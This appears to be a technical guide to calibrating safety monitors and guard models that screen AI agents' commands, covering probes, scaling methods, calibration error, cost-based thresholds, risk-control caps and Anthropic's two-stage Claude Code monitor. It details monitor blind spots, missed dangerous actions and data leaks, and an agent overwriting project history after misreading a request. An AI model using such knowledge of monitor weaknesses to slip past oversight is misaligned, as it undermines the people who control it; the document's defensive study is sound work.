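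For a receiving program, the order of the scores probably matters more than their scale. A builder with labelled cases can often correct a bad scale afterwards by fitting the scores to observed frequencies, but this can't separate two commands that both scored 95. That favours token probabilities where they are available. This conclusion is weaker for monitors built on the newest proprietary models, because Hu's six models were small and fairly old, and Hsiao's results suggest that newer models state their confidence better.

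### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes some of these numbers and returns a score. It needs access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples to train on, but once trained it takes very little compute to run.

Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was correct. They took the activations from a middle layer at the last token, fitted a linear model to 4,000 labelled examples, and compared it with stated confidence and with ten repeated runs. The eight judges, which included Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models, had to choose the better of two answers. With Llama 70B as the judge, the average calibration error depended heavily on the benchmark:

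| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out correctness tasks like those in training | 13.1 points | 2.5 points |
| JudgeBench, new and difficult | 14.5 points | 7.7 points |
| RewardBench, new and easier | 4.5 points | 6.7 points |

The probe used about a tenth as much compute as the repeated runs. Its main advantage over stated confidence was that its scores matched the judges' actual accuracy more closely. On JudgeBench, for five of the seven judges compared, the two methods were within two points of each other at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones.

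The results reversed on RewardBench because the benchmark is easy. A judge that always reports 95% confidence looks well calibrated on a test where it is right 95% of the time, while the probes, trained on harder examples, were too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues consider this caution desirable where mistakes are serious, but it would lead a receiving program to run unnecessary second checks. Live monitoring may well resemble RewardBench, since most commands are harmless and a verdict of "safe" is usually right. The builder will probably also need to retrain the probe whenever the judge changes.

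A probe can also predict harm directly from the activations of the agent's own model. The model computes these anyway, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out, so the program needs no separate monitor for the first pass. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that a probe uses roughly a millionth of the computation of a separate language-model monitor. It also finds that probes detect malicious inputs better if the builder adds a classification instruction after the input. All its tests used chat-style text, and it calls extending the results to agents' tool calls a conjecture.

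Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes get better results than prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its best system uses the probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low and passes the remaining cases, roughly 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars are wide.

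Probes also have blind spots. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared a probe with a production guard model at similar false alarm rates, 3.7% and 3.0%. The probe's detection rate for jailbreaks was 31 percentage points higher, and it could also evaluate attacks on agents, which the guard model didn't support. But the probe caught only 64.7% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for the guard model.

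### When the provider hides the numbers

Many builders can't choose freely among these methods. Outside customers of a closed model don't get its activations, which rules out probes, and providers have been withdrawing token probabilities too. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return up to 20 candidate tokens, GPT-5 returns none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. *CorrectGuard* could get only verdicts from its GPT-5.4 evaluators because the model's interface gave it no token probabilities.

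Even a list of five candidates may omit "unsafe" if the model gives "safe" a probability close to 1. The probability of "unsafe" is then between zero and that of the fifth candidate, and the program should record that upper limit, not zero.

If a closed model provides no token probabilities, a builder who wants to keep it can only use stated confidence and repeated runs. Averaging the stated confidence over several runs gives more distinct values than either method alone, but each extra run takes more compute. The builder can instead switch to a guard model with downloadable weights, which allows both token probabilities and probes but may be less capable.

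A commercial filter that returns only a decision leaves even fewer options, because it doesn't report a confidence and may give the same answer every time it is run on the same input. The outside evaluators in *CorrectGuard* can be used here because they need only the input and the filter's decision. Several of them, including fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, return a graded score, but the builder then has to run and check a second model.

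## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

A monitor's builder turns its scores into calibrated probabilities by labeling a sample of commands and fitting a map from score to the frequency observed in the labels. The fitting takes seconds, so most of the effort goes into labeling. The number of labels limits how far anyone can trust the result.

### Collecting labels and fitting a map

The builder draws commands from the traffic that the monitor will screen, and reviewers label each one harmful or harmless. This calibration set must include low-scoring commands so that the builder can learn how often a command scored 0.05 is harmful. The builder then fits the map from scores to probabilities on one part of the set and checks it on the other. Commands from the same session resemble each other, so they should all go into the same part. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the machine-learning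 library scikit-learn, also advises against fitting the map on the classifier's own training data. A monitor usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, so a map fitted on them would leave its scores too extreme.

If the monitor only outputs 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, the map can be a five-row table of the share of commands at each score that are harmful. Finer scores need a curve, and the standard methods differ in how much they assume about its shape. A useful starting point is the score's logit, *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.99. For a score from token probabilities, *z* is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe".

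Temperature scaling divides *z* by a single constant, the temperature *T*:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. The builder chooses the *T* with the lowest log loss, a measure of error explained below. Hu did this for six general-purpose moderators, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0.99 becomes 85% at a temperature of 2.7 and 62% at 9.0. The models' calibration errors fell by factors of 2.8 to 6.0. No verdicts changed, because every score stays on the same side of 50%.

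This is also the method's weakness. If a monitor scores a group of commands at 0.73 and only 12% of them are harmful, no temperature can bring the group below 50%. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, adds a shift:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*az* + *b*)))

With *a* = 1 and *b* = −3, a score of 0.73 becomes 12% and a score of 0.27 becomes 1.8%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case in which *b* is zero. The shift *b* helps when a monitor's probabilities are all too high or all too low. Flach, in a tutorial on calibration, describes such classifiers as overconfident about one class and underconfident about the other. Llama-3.1-8B may be one of these, since it flagged 85% of the harmless texts in Hu's test.

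Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. It sorts the cases by score and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the labels. For example, if four groups of 100 commands, ordered from lowest to highest score, are 1%, 6%, 4% and 30% harmful, the method merges the middle two groups and assigns both 5%.

Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can follow almost any rising curve but requires labeled examples for each step. If the lowest-scored harmful command in the calibration set has a score of 0.04, every command below 0.04 gets a probability of exactly 0%. A program that multiplies this probability by the possible damage will then allow such a command, however severe the damage could be. With a few dozen harmful cases, temperature or Platt scaling is safer. Isotonic regression probably needs several hundred, spread over the range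 of scores that matters.

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the classifiers of its time. Neural networks were among the few that gave good probabilities without either method, but we can no longer safely assume this of the large networks in today's guard models.

Contextual calibration is for builders with no labels at all. The builder gives the monitor an input with no content, such as a space or "N/A", and treats any preference in its answer as bias. Each later probability is then divided by the matching probability for the empty input, and the two results are rescaled to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 90.5% probability of being safe. If it gives a prompt 30% for "unsafe" and 70% for "safe", the corrected probability of "unsafe" is

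(0.30 / 0.095) / (0.30 / 0.095 + 0.70 / 0.905) = 80%

This amounts to a Platt shift that comes from one blank input instead of labels. It can reverse verdicts, as it does here. It also assumes that a neutral monitor would give a blank input even odds of being safe, which seems doubtful because a blank prompt is safe.

### Measuring calibration error

To check the map, the builder groups the remaining labelled cases by stated probability and compares each group's average with its observed frequency. Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

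ECE = Σ (*n*_group / *N*) × |stated − observed|

Here is an invented check on 1,000 commands from the test set, of which 100 are harmful:

| Average stated probability | Commands | Harmful | Observed share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 700 | 7 | 1% | 1 point | 0.7 |
| 20% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| 96% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 20 points | 1.0 |

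The total is only 5.2 points because most of the commands are in the first row, where the scores are nearly right, and they dilute the 20-point gaps in the last two rows. The dilution would be worse on live traffic, where harmless commands are even more common.

Studies of guard models usually measure calibration using the model's confidence in the label it chose, rather than its probability of harm. A command with a 2% probability of harm counts as a "safe" verdict with 98% confidence, and researchers check how often such verdicts are right. This puts the first and last rows of the table in the same group, from 90% to 100% confidence. The group's 750 verdicts have an average confidence of 97.9%, and 97.5% of them are right. The errors nearly cancel because the "safe" verdicts were slightly too cautious and the far fewer "unsafe" ones were much too confident. The ECE for the same monitor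 drops from 5.2 to 3.8 points.

Merging groups in this way can cancel errors but never add to them, so the ECE for confidence can't exceed the ECE for the probability of harm, provided the groups match. A receiving program that acts on the probability of harm needs the ECE for that probability, so the builder should convert every verdict to a probability of harm before measuring calibration.

### What a small error can hide

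A monitor that gives every live command the base rate, 0.1%, is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. So is a monitor that gives 9% to 100 of 10,000 commands, 9 of them harmful, and about 0.01% to the other 9,900, 1 of them harmful. With the first monitor, the program minimizes its losses by allowing every command, and it loses 1,000 units on the 10 harmful ones. With the second, it can send the 100 suspicious commands to a second check, losing 100 units on the checks and another 100 on the harmful command it misses.

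Two other measures do distinguish between these monitors. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over harmful cases and −ln(1 − *p*) over harmless ones. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| | Always 0.1% | Singles out 100 commands |
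| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.00100 | 0.00092 |
| Log loss | 0.0079 | 0.0040 |
| Units lost | 1,000 | 200 |

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper scoring rules, so only the true probability gives the best expected score. If the true chance of harm is *q*, the expected Brier score for stating *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A monitor therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging, but it can by learning to tell riskier cases from safer ones. When harm is rare, log loss shows this improvement much more clearly. In the table, log loss halves while the Brier score falls by only 8%.

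Log loss sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. A harmful command given a 10% probability of being harmful adds 2.3 to the total, and one given 0.01% adds 9.2. For the same two commands, the Brier score adds 0.81 and almost 1. A builder who reports both scores alongside the miss rate and the false alarm rate is unlikely to overlook a useless monitor. Hu's results show why the error rates are needed. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE and log loss of the five models in the main ranking, but it missed 54% of the harmful texts.

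No measure of calibration makes up for having too few labels. Suppose that 1,000 labelled commands have probabilities near 1% and that 10 of them are harmful. The observed share matches the predicted one, but the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the running example, allowing one of these commands would lose 0.5 units on average at the lower end and 1.8 at the upper end, while a second check loses 1. So 1,000 labels are too few to tell which option loses less. Four times as many would narrow the interval to between 0.7% and 1.4%.

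At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen live commands to find 10 harmful ones. They can save effort by labelling more commands in the score ranges where the program's action changes, as long as they choose at random within each range. Small samples also tend to inflate ECE, because random noise in each group counts as a gap. Hu pooled the seven benchmarks partly for this reason.

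### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, most of them overconfident, on twelve public datasets. Six could classify prompts, and all nine could classify responses. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. These figures are for confidence in the chosen label, so the errors in the probability of harm may have been larger.

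WildGuard's average combines results ranging from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. On adversarial prompts, which use jailbreaks to disguise a harmful request, its F1 score was 92.8% and its ECE was 34.9%. (F1 combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught, and 100% is perfect.) The verdicts were mostly right, but a program that used the confidence to decide which verdicts to double-check would have chosen badly. ECE has no sign, so the 34.9% doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

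Part of the problem seems to be that guard models react to the prompt when they are supposed to judge the response. When Liu and colleagues replaced the assistant's response with a space, Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one. A blank response is harmless in both cases, so the model was largely judging the prompt.

The standard fixes helped less than Hu's results would suggest. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on XSTest, a small prompt set that includes many harmless prompts with alarming wording, and applied it to the other datasets. Temperature scaling lowered the average error on responses for eight of the nine models, usually by one to three points, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for five of the six models but raised WildGuard's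 from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction shifts ordinary prompts strongly towards "unsafe".

The results most likely differ because of where the labels came from. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled texts and tested it on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted on one kind of text and tested on others, which is closer to calibrating a monitor on a public benchmark and then deploying it. Labels from the monitor's own traffic improve calibration more than a more sophisticated formula does.

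All of these guard models date from 2024 or earlier. Lek and colleagues compared newer ones with some of the same generation, averaging over seven datasets:

| Guard model | Released | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 2024 | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
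| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

The newer models were no better calibrated than these older ones. Llama Guard 4 has almost the same ECE as NemoGuard, but its log loss is more than three times as high. It is also higher than 0.69, the log loss of a model that gives every text a 50% chance of being unsafe. Llama Guard 4's Brier score is not nearly as poor, which suggests that most of its log loss came from a minority of texts where it was nearly certain and wrong.

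Guard models can be well calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a guard model for text and images that returns a label without generating any text first. Its ECE was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The paper also tested a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of that model's scores were at 0 or 1, which leaves very few distinct scores to map to observed frequencies.

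Guard models that are well calibrated on chat can be badly calibrated on agents' actions, so a builder who monitors a coding agent can't rely on calibration figures from chat. *UniGuard* tested six public guard models on records of agents' actions and on two sets of cases with custom policies. Each model had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of the three. A small version of Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and responses but 49 points on the agents' records. AgentDoG, a guard model built for such records, gave the best verdicts on them but still had an ECE of 34 points.

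The study's own model reduced the average error on the three tests to 7.9 points, compared with 18.5 for temperature scaling on the same training material and about 30 for a version without calibration. The researchers rewrote each training case in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record, and trained the model to match its confidence on one form to how reliably it labelled the others. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training a guard model to score paraphrases consistently also improved its calibration.

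Published calibration figures can differ even for the same model. *UniGuard* reports an ECE of 4.5% for the small Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8%. Qwen3Guard has a middle label between safe and unsafe, and Lek and colleagues used its "strict" mode, which counts that label as unsafe. The two studies also report quite different F1 scores for the model, so they probably separated safe from unsafe differently. A builder who uses either figure needs to know which setting produced it.

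### Which event the probability refers to

Monitors can disagree partly because they define "unsafe" differently, and even similar probabilities can refer to different events. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a partly written response will end up unsafe. After the first few tokens, the method generates 16 continuations and uses the share that a judge model labels unsafe as the target. On one dataset, the ProbGuard monitor had an expected calibration error of 0.025 against this target, compared with 0.098 for the best existing monitor. But the existing monitor was trained to judge the text so far, not to forecast the rest, so some of its error comes from being scored on a different event.

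Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate the chance that a guard model's verdict conflicts with the deployer's written policy. They train separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Applying Platt scaling separately to each type of verdict gave an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.011 and 0.014. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the labels, so the estimate is strictly the chance that GPT-5-Nano would disagree with the verdict after reading the policy. Its agreement with human labels on the two datasets, measured by kappa, was 0.84 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

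The human labels used as a standard also vary. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel prompts from a public safety dataset that a set of classifiers had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. The new labels matched the old ones 72% of the time, and agreement between the annotators had a kappa of 0.55. Agreement should be higher on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose these prompts for their difficulty, but a receiving program has the most use for a probability in doubtful cases.

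*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces such disagreement to three causes. Some annotators make mistakes, such as rating the prompt instead of the response, which better instructions or a second look can fix. Some policies are ambiguous, for example about how to rate a refusal that still explains where to search, and the builder should rewrite them before calibrating anything. And some annotators hold different values, for instance about sexual content, and more labels won't remove that disagreement.

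Builders often settle disagreements between reviewers by majority vote, which changes the event being predicted. Suppose 7 of 10 reviewers call a command harmful. The majority label is "harmful", so a calibration map fitted to such labels learns to give similar commands a probability near 100%, although a randomly chosen reviewer would flag them only 70% of the time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against the labels of randomly drawn annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%.

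Conversely, a model can look badly calibrated because it reports annotator disagreement accurately. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) gives the example of an ideal model that reports the annotators' exact vote shares. Measured against majority labels, this model is always right but rarely 100% confident. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, has a small version of this problem. The classifiers learn to predict the percentage of annotators who put a text in a category. They flag a text at 50% or above, but the evaluation counts it as belonging to the category only if at least 60% of annotators put it there. If a classifier correctly predicted 55%, its prediction would therefore count as a false alarm.

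A builder who wants the chance that a random reviewer would object can calibrate on individual labels without combining them by vote. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen annotation per case worked as well for calibration as the full spread of votes. Their tests used images and sentence pairs, not safety labels, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the subject.

A vote share can differ from the probability that a command does harm. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) illustrates this with multiple-choice questions, where a 60% vote share is calibrated only if the winning answer is correct for 60% of the questions with that share, which isn't guaranteed. If ten reviewers all overlook the same encoded instruction, 0% of them will flag a dangerous command. Guard models used as annotators can also share blind spots. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) labels data with three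 guard models, calling a case safe or unsafe only if all three agree and giving the rest an intermediate level. This preserves the disagreement, but the models can still all be wrong when they agree.

In the running example, the 100 units are the loss from real damage, so the event being predicted should be something like "this command destroys data that the user wanted to keep". For commands that ran, the builder can sometimes use what happened instead of a reviewer's opinion, such as when a user asks for a deleted branch back. Reviewers still have to judge blocked commands, which leave no such record. An insulting joke may have no later outcome to check, in which case it is reasonable to predict the share of reviewers who would flag it.

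## Choosing thresholds and actions

Even if the monitor is well calibrated, so that about 3% of the commands it scores at 3% are harmful, the builder still has to decide what the receiving program does with those commands. The builder can work this out from how bad each kind of mistake would be, or can cap the rate of one kind and accept the resulting rate of the other.

### Thresholds from costs

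Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out how to use costs: for each case, take the action with the lowest expected cost. In the running example, a command with a probability *p* of being harmful loses 100*p* units on average if the program allows it and 5(1 − *p*) if the program blocks it. The two are equal when

100*p* = 5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 5/105 ≈ 4.8%

A program that can only allow or block should therefore block a command when the probability that it is harmful is above 4.8%. At that threshold, 20 of every 21 blocked commands are harmless, but the expected loss from blocking is still no greater than from allowing. Multiplying the losses from both kinds of error by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so the builder only needs to know that missing a harmful command is about 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

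A second check results in a loss of 1 unit whether or not the command is harmful. Allowing has a lower expected loss than checking when 100*p* is less than 1, and blocking has a lower expected loss than checking when 5(1 − *p*) is less than 1. So the program should allow commands with a probability of harm below 1%, check those from 1% to 80%, and block those above 80%.

Adding a second check as a third action can greatly reduce the total loss. The calibrated monitor described earlier singled out 100 of 10,000 commands, 9 of them harmful, and left 1 harmful command among the rest. A program that can only allow or block commands blocks the 100, losing 455 units on the 91 harmless ones and 100 on the harmful command it misses. With the second check, the total loss drops from 555 units to 200. If each check added more than 4.8 units of loss, however, either allowing or blocking would lose less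 at every probability.

The 80% threshold also relies on the assumption that the second check is always right. Suppose instead that it lets through 10% of the harmful commands it sees and blocks 5% of the harmless ones, which is close to how Claude Code's reasoning check performs. Checking a command then loses, on average,

1 + 0.10 × 100*p* + 0.05 × 5(1 − *p*)

The lower threshold rises only from 1% to 1.4%, but the upper one falls from 80% to 25%. At a 50% chance of harm, harmful commands that the check misses cause an average loss of 5 units, twice the average loss from blocking. A builder who sends every doubtful command to an imperfect check is probably sending some that the program should block.

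Damage also differs between commands, and the thresholds should move with it. Elkan uses credit card payments as an illustration, where the bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment it approves. With his figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $5,000 payment at about 2%. The same calculation for the coding agent, again with a perfect check, gives:

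| Damage if the command is harmful | Allow below | Block above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 units (a temporary file) | 25% | 80% |
| 100 units (the running example) | 1% | 80% |
| 5,000 units (a production database) | 0.02% | 80% |

The upper threshold does not change because a perfect check prevents the damage just as blocking does. The choice between checking and blocking depends only on the loss from running the check and the loss from a needless block.

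The 0.02% threshold in the last row is hard to use. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.02% of a group of commands are harmful, the builder would need about 15,000 labelled commands from that group with no harmful one among them. It makes more sense to send every command covered by that row to the check, whatever its score. Anthropic goes further in Claude Code, where it designed the monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

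Costs are easy to miscount, and Elkan warns against measuring them from different baselines. Suppose the builder charges 5 units for the work lost when the program blocks a harmless command, and also credits 5 units for the work done when it allows one. That counts the same work twice and raises the threshold for blocking from 4.8% to 9.1%.

### Capping an error rate

Many builders have no trusted estimates of how bad each kind of error would be. A product team may instead require that the monitor interrupt no more than 1% of harmless conversations. *Risk control* methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate under such a cap.

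Schirmer and colleagues apply two of these methods to a monitor that reads an answer as a language model writes it. The monitor's score is the probability that the text is *safe*. It raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ, so a higher λ produces more alarms. A λ of 0.2 means stopping the answer once the chance of harm exceeds 80%.

In *conformal risk control*, the builder runs the monitor on *n* harmless answers and picks the largest λ for which

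(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × observed false alarm rate + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ cap

If *k* of the answers set off an alarm, the left side is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 999 harmless answers and a cap of 1%, the builder can raise λ until 9 of them set off an alarm, since 10/1,000 is 1%.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, not for each one. If many builders followed the rule with 999 answers each, a little under half would have a true false alarm rate above 1%, offset by lower rates among the others.

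The stricter version limits the share of unlucky builders, for example to 5%. It computes an upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate at each λ and takes the largest λ whose limit is under the cap. With 999 answers and an exact binomial limit, the builder can accept only 4 false alarms instead of 9. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious limit. The stricter version lowers λ, so the monitor misses more harm.

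They tested both versions on mathematics problems, where an alarm should mean that the solution is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate model scored each step. Both versions kept their guarantees over ten runs. The monitors raised alarms about halfway through the wrong solutions. A more complex method based on sequential hypothesis tests raised alarms later but caught more of the errors.

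On harmful text, the false alarm rate again stayed under its cap, but the share of harm caught depended on the model supplying the scores. A model trained to detect harm token by token caught nearly all of it when tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. Llama Guard, scoring conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, never caught as much as 80% of the harm. The method can enforce the cap even when the scores are poor, but the monitor then misses more harm.

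The builder can instead cap misses by running the same procedure on harmful cases and taking the *smallest* λ that meets the cap. In the mathematics test, a low cap on misses led to a high false alarm rate.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the average guarantee assumes the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same traffic. The guarantee also assumes that the error either never rises or never falls as the threshold increases. False alarms and misses both meet this condition, because lowering the threshold for an alarm can only add false alarms and remove misses.

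The share of flags that are wrong can fall and then rise as a program flags more commands. Suppose the four most suspicious commands are, in order, harmless, harmful, harmful and harmless. As the program flags one, two, three and then all four, the share of wrong flags goes from 100% to 50%, 33% and back to 50%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that for errors like this, the standard procedure can overshoot its cap by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof can rely on stability instead, which roughly means that leaving out one calibration case hardly changes the result. A builder who wants to cap the share of wrong flags would have to establish that stability first.

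### How many labelled cases a cap needs

If the true false alarm rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *m* independent harmless cases would be 0.999^*m*. That chance has to be small before a clean record means much. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the resulting minimum for a cap α and an accepted chance δ of being wrong:

*m* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 10%, a builder needs 29 harmless commands without a false alarm. A cap of 1% requires 299, and a cap of 0.1% requires 2,995. A single false alarm raises the requirement for the 0.1% cap to about 4,700. The average guarantee needs only 999 commands for that cap, again with no false alarm.

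Builders need harmful commands to check a cap on the miss rate, but most live traffic is harmless. Even if Claude Code's monitor had caught all 52 of the real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test, the result would have shown only that the miss rate was below 5.6%, with 95% confidence. Confirming a 5% cap at that confidence takes at least 59 harmful commands, even if the monitor misses none. If 0.1% of commands are harmful, a builder would have to label about 59,000 randomly chosen commands to find that many.

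The cases also have to be independent, but an agent's actions often aren't. In one of Gao's tests, on agents using business software through a browser, the calibration data contained only 23 separate harmless tasks. That was too few for even a 10% cap, so the procedure did not set a threshold. The monitor might otherwise have seemed ready to use, since its AUROC was 0.87.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-action tasks. A builder who cares about interrupted tasks should therefore count each task once and record whether anything in it set off an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues count whole answers this way.

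Even with enough cases, the guarantee fails if the traffic changes. Gao calibrated monitors for a tool-using agent on 100 harmless cases, with false alarms capped at 10%. On new tasks, the monitors' false alarm rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. Even the lowest rate, 14 of 75 cases, would have had only about a 0.2% chance of being that high if the new tasks had resembled the old ones.

Gao's study also shows that a monitor can stay within its false-alarm cap and still miss unsafe attempts. One monitor in the same test had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5% cap, it raised no false alarms and caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

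### Costs or caps

A builder who sets the threshold by weighing mistakes needs a number for how bad each kind of mistake is, and probabilities that are accurate near the threshold. Using a cap requires neither, because the threshold then depends only on how the monitor ranks the cases. A score of 0.95 can correspond to a true probability of 40% without causing trouble, as long as riskier cases score higher.

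A cap on the false alarm rate doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose two monitors each check the same 10,000 live commands, of which 10 are harmful, and both meet a cap of 0.1% by wrongly flagging about 10 commands. If the first also catches 8 of the harmful commands, about 8 of its 18 flags are right. If the second catches only 1, about 1 of its 11 flags is right.

The loss estimates may well be wrong, but moderate errors in them do limited damage. If harm in the running example causes a loss of 200 units instead of 100, the program should start checking at 0.5%, not 1%. A builder who used the old estimate loses at most 1 extra unit on each command with a chance of harm between 0.5% and 1%. An overconfident monitor is more dangerous. It can report a probability below the 1% threshold for a command with a 10% chance of harm, and allowing that command loses 10 units on average.

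For classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities, Elkan suggests trying different thresholds on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. This requires cost figures but no calibration. The labelled cases must have the same share of harm as live traffic, or be weighted to correct for the difference. In the running example, 10% of the test set is harmful but only 0.1% of live traffic is, so an uncorrected search would choose a threshold that flags far too many cases.

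A builder who has to work under a cap can check how it weighs misses against false alarms. If 2% of the commands scoring right at the capped threshold are harmful, blocking there implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If nobody on the team agrees with that ratio, the cap is probably wrong.

### Claude Code's two stages

Anthropic's auto mode shows how these choices work in a product with many users. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

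Anthropic tuned the fast filter to miss little and relied on the reasoning check to remove its false alarms.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The check removes about 95% of the false alarms and lets through roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs, which Anthropic doesn't state. Here are the same rates applied to 10,000 live commands in the running example:

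| | Harmless commands blocked | Harmful commands missed | Total cost if harm costs 100 | Total cost if harm costs 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 849 | 0.7 | 4,312 | 4,906 |
| Filter and reasoning check | 40 | 1.7 | 1,228 | 2,758 |

With the losses assumed in the example, the program would do slightly better with no monitor. The two-stage monitor becomes worthwhile only when the average harm exceeds about 127 units. These losses are invented, and a leaked credential could easily do thousands of times as much harm as a needless block. But even with a false alarm rate of only 0.4%, about 40 of the 48 blocked commands in the example are harmless.

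Anthropic also made false alarms less disruptive by letting a blocked agent carry on, so each one usually leads to only one extra attempt. Otherwise, even a 0.4% false alarm rate would be a nuisance, because a session of 200 actions with independent errors has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Under the cost formula, less disruptive false alarms justify a lower threshold, which makes the monitor more cautious.

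Moving the threshold probably wouldn't fix most of the misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Changes to the prompt either didn't help or did more harm than good.

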